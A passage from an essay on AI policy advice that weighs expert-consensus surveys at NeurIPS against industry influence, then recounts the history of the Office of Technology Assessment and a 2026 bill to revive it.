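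His second reply is convincing for narrow questions. A debate on how well a test detects planted flaws could change minds, and the surveys would show how many. But on catastrophic risk, seeking consensus can mislead. Bommasani acknowledges the criticism that the IPCC concentrates on expected outcomes its authors can agree on and plays down extreme ones. Extreme outcomes are what many AI policy analysts worry about most, and what experts disagree about most.

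Industry influence is a bigger obstacle than he allows. He admits that NeurIPS depends heavily on AI companies for money and that company employees attend in large numbers and help lead it. He thinks the conference can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. But NeurIPS can't hand the whole question of AI regulation to a conference with different sponsors, the way a reviewer with a conflict can hand a paper to somebody else. It could at least publish survey results separately for people who work at AI companies and people who don't. If 70% of academics but only 30% of company researchers thought a test was reliable, legislators would want to know.

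### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give it neutral advice on science and technology. Its governing board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and its reports compared policy options without recommending any. For each large study, staff consulted a panel of outside experts and representatives of interest groups, but took sole responsibility for the text.

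This design didn't prevent accusations of bias. In the 1980s the office published studies that gave reasons to doubt that President Reagan's proposed missile defences would work, which angered the programme's supporters. Others complained that its studies often took more than a year, so Congress sometimes voted before reading them. Republicans won both houses in 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending, and in 1995 they stopped funding the office, although some Republicans fought to keep it. The office cost about $22 million a year, a very small part of the legislative budget.

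Neutrality may even have made the office easier to close. Legislators of both parties used its work, but it never gave either party the arguments and draft language that Heritage gave conservatives, so it may have had no one willing to fight for its budget. But the office lasted more than twenty years, and an openly partisan one would probably have lost its funding the first time the other party took control.

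In late October 2026 Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to revive the Office of Technology Assessment as the Congressional Office of Technology. Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* that the co-sponsors include Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and that similar bills failed in earlier Congresses. The new office would have to answer legislators' questions within two weeks, which addresses the old complaint about delay. It would also coordinate with the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service, which have taken over some of the old office's work.

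The bill would let the office borrow scientists and engineers from universities, companies and research groups for up to a year. Congress would get current knowledge of AI cheaply, but an engineer who expects to return to OpenAI or Google has an obvious conflict of interest when a legislator asks her about audits. The office could ask these experts to explain how the technology works and have its permanent staff compare policies.

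The bill provides no budget for permanent staff. The most recent request for a revived office was $6 million, little more than a quarter of what the old one spent, before adjusting for three decades of inflation. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
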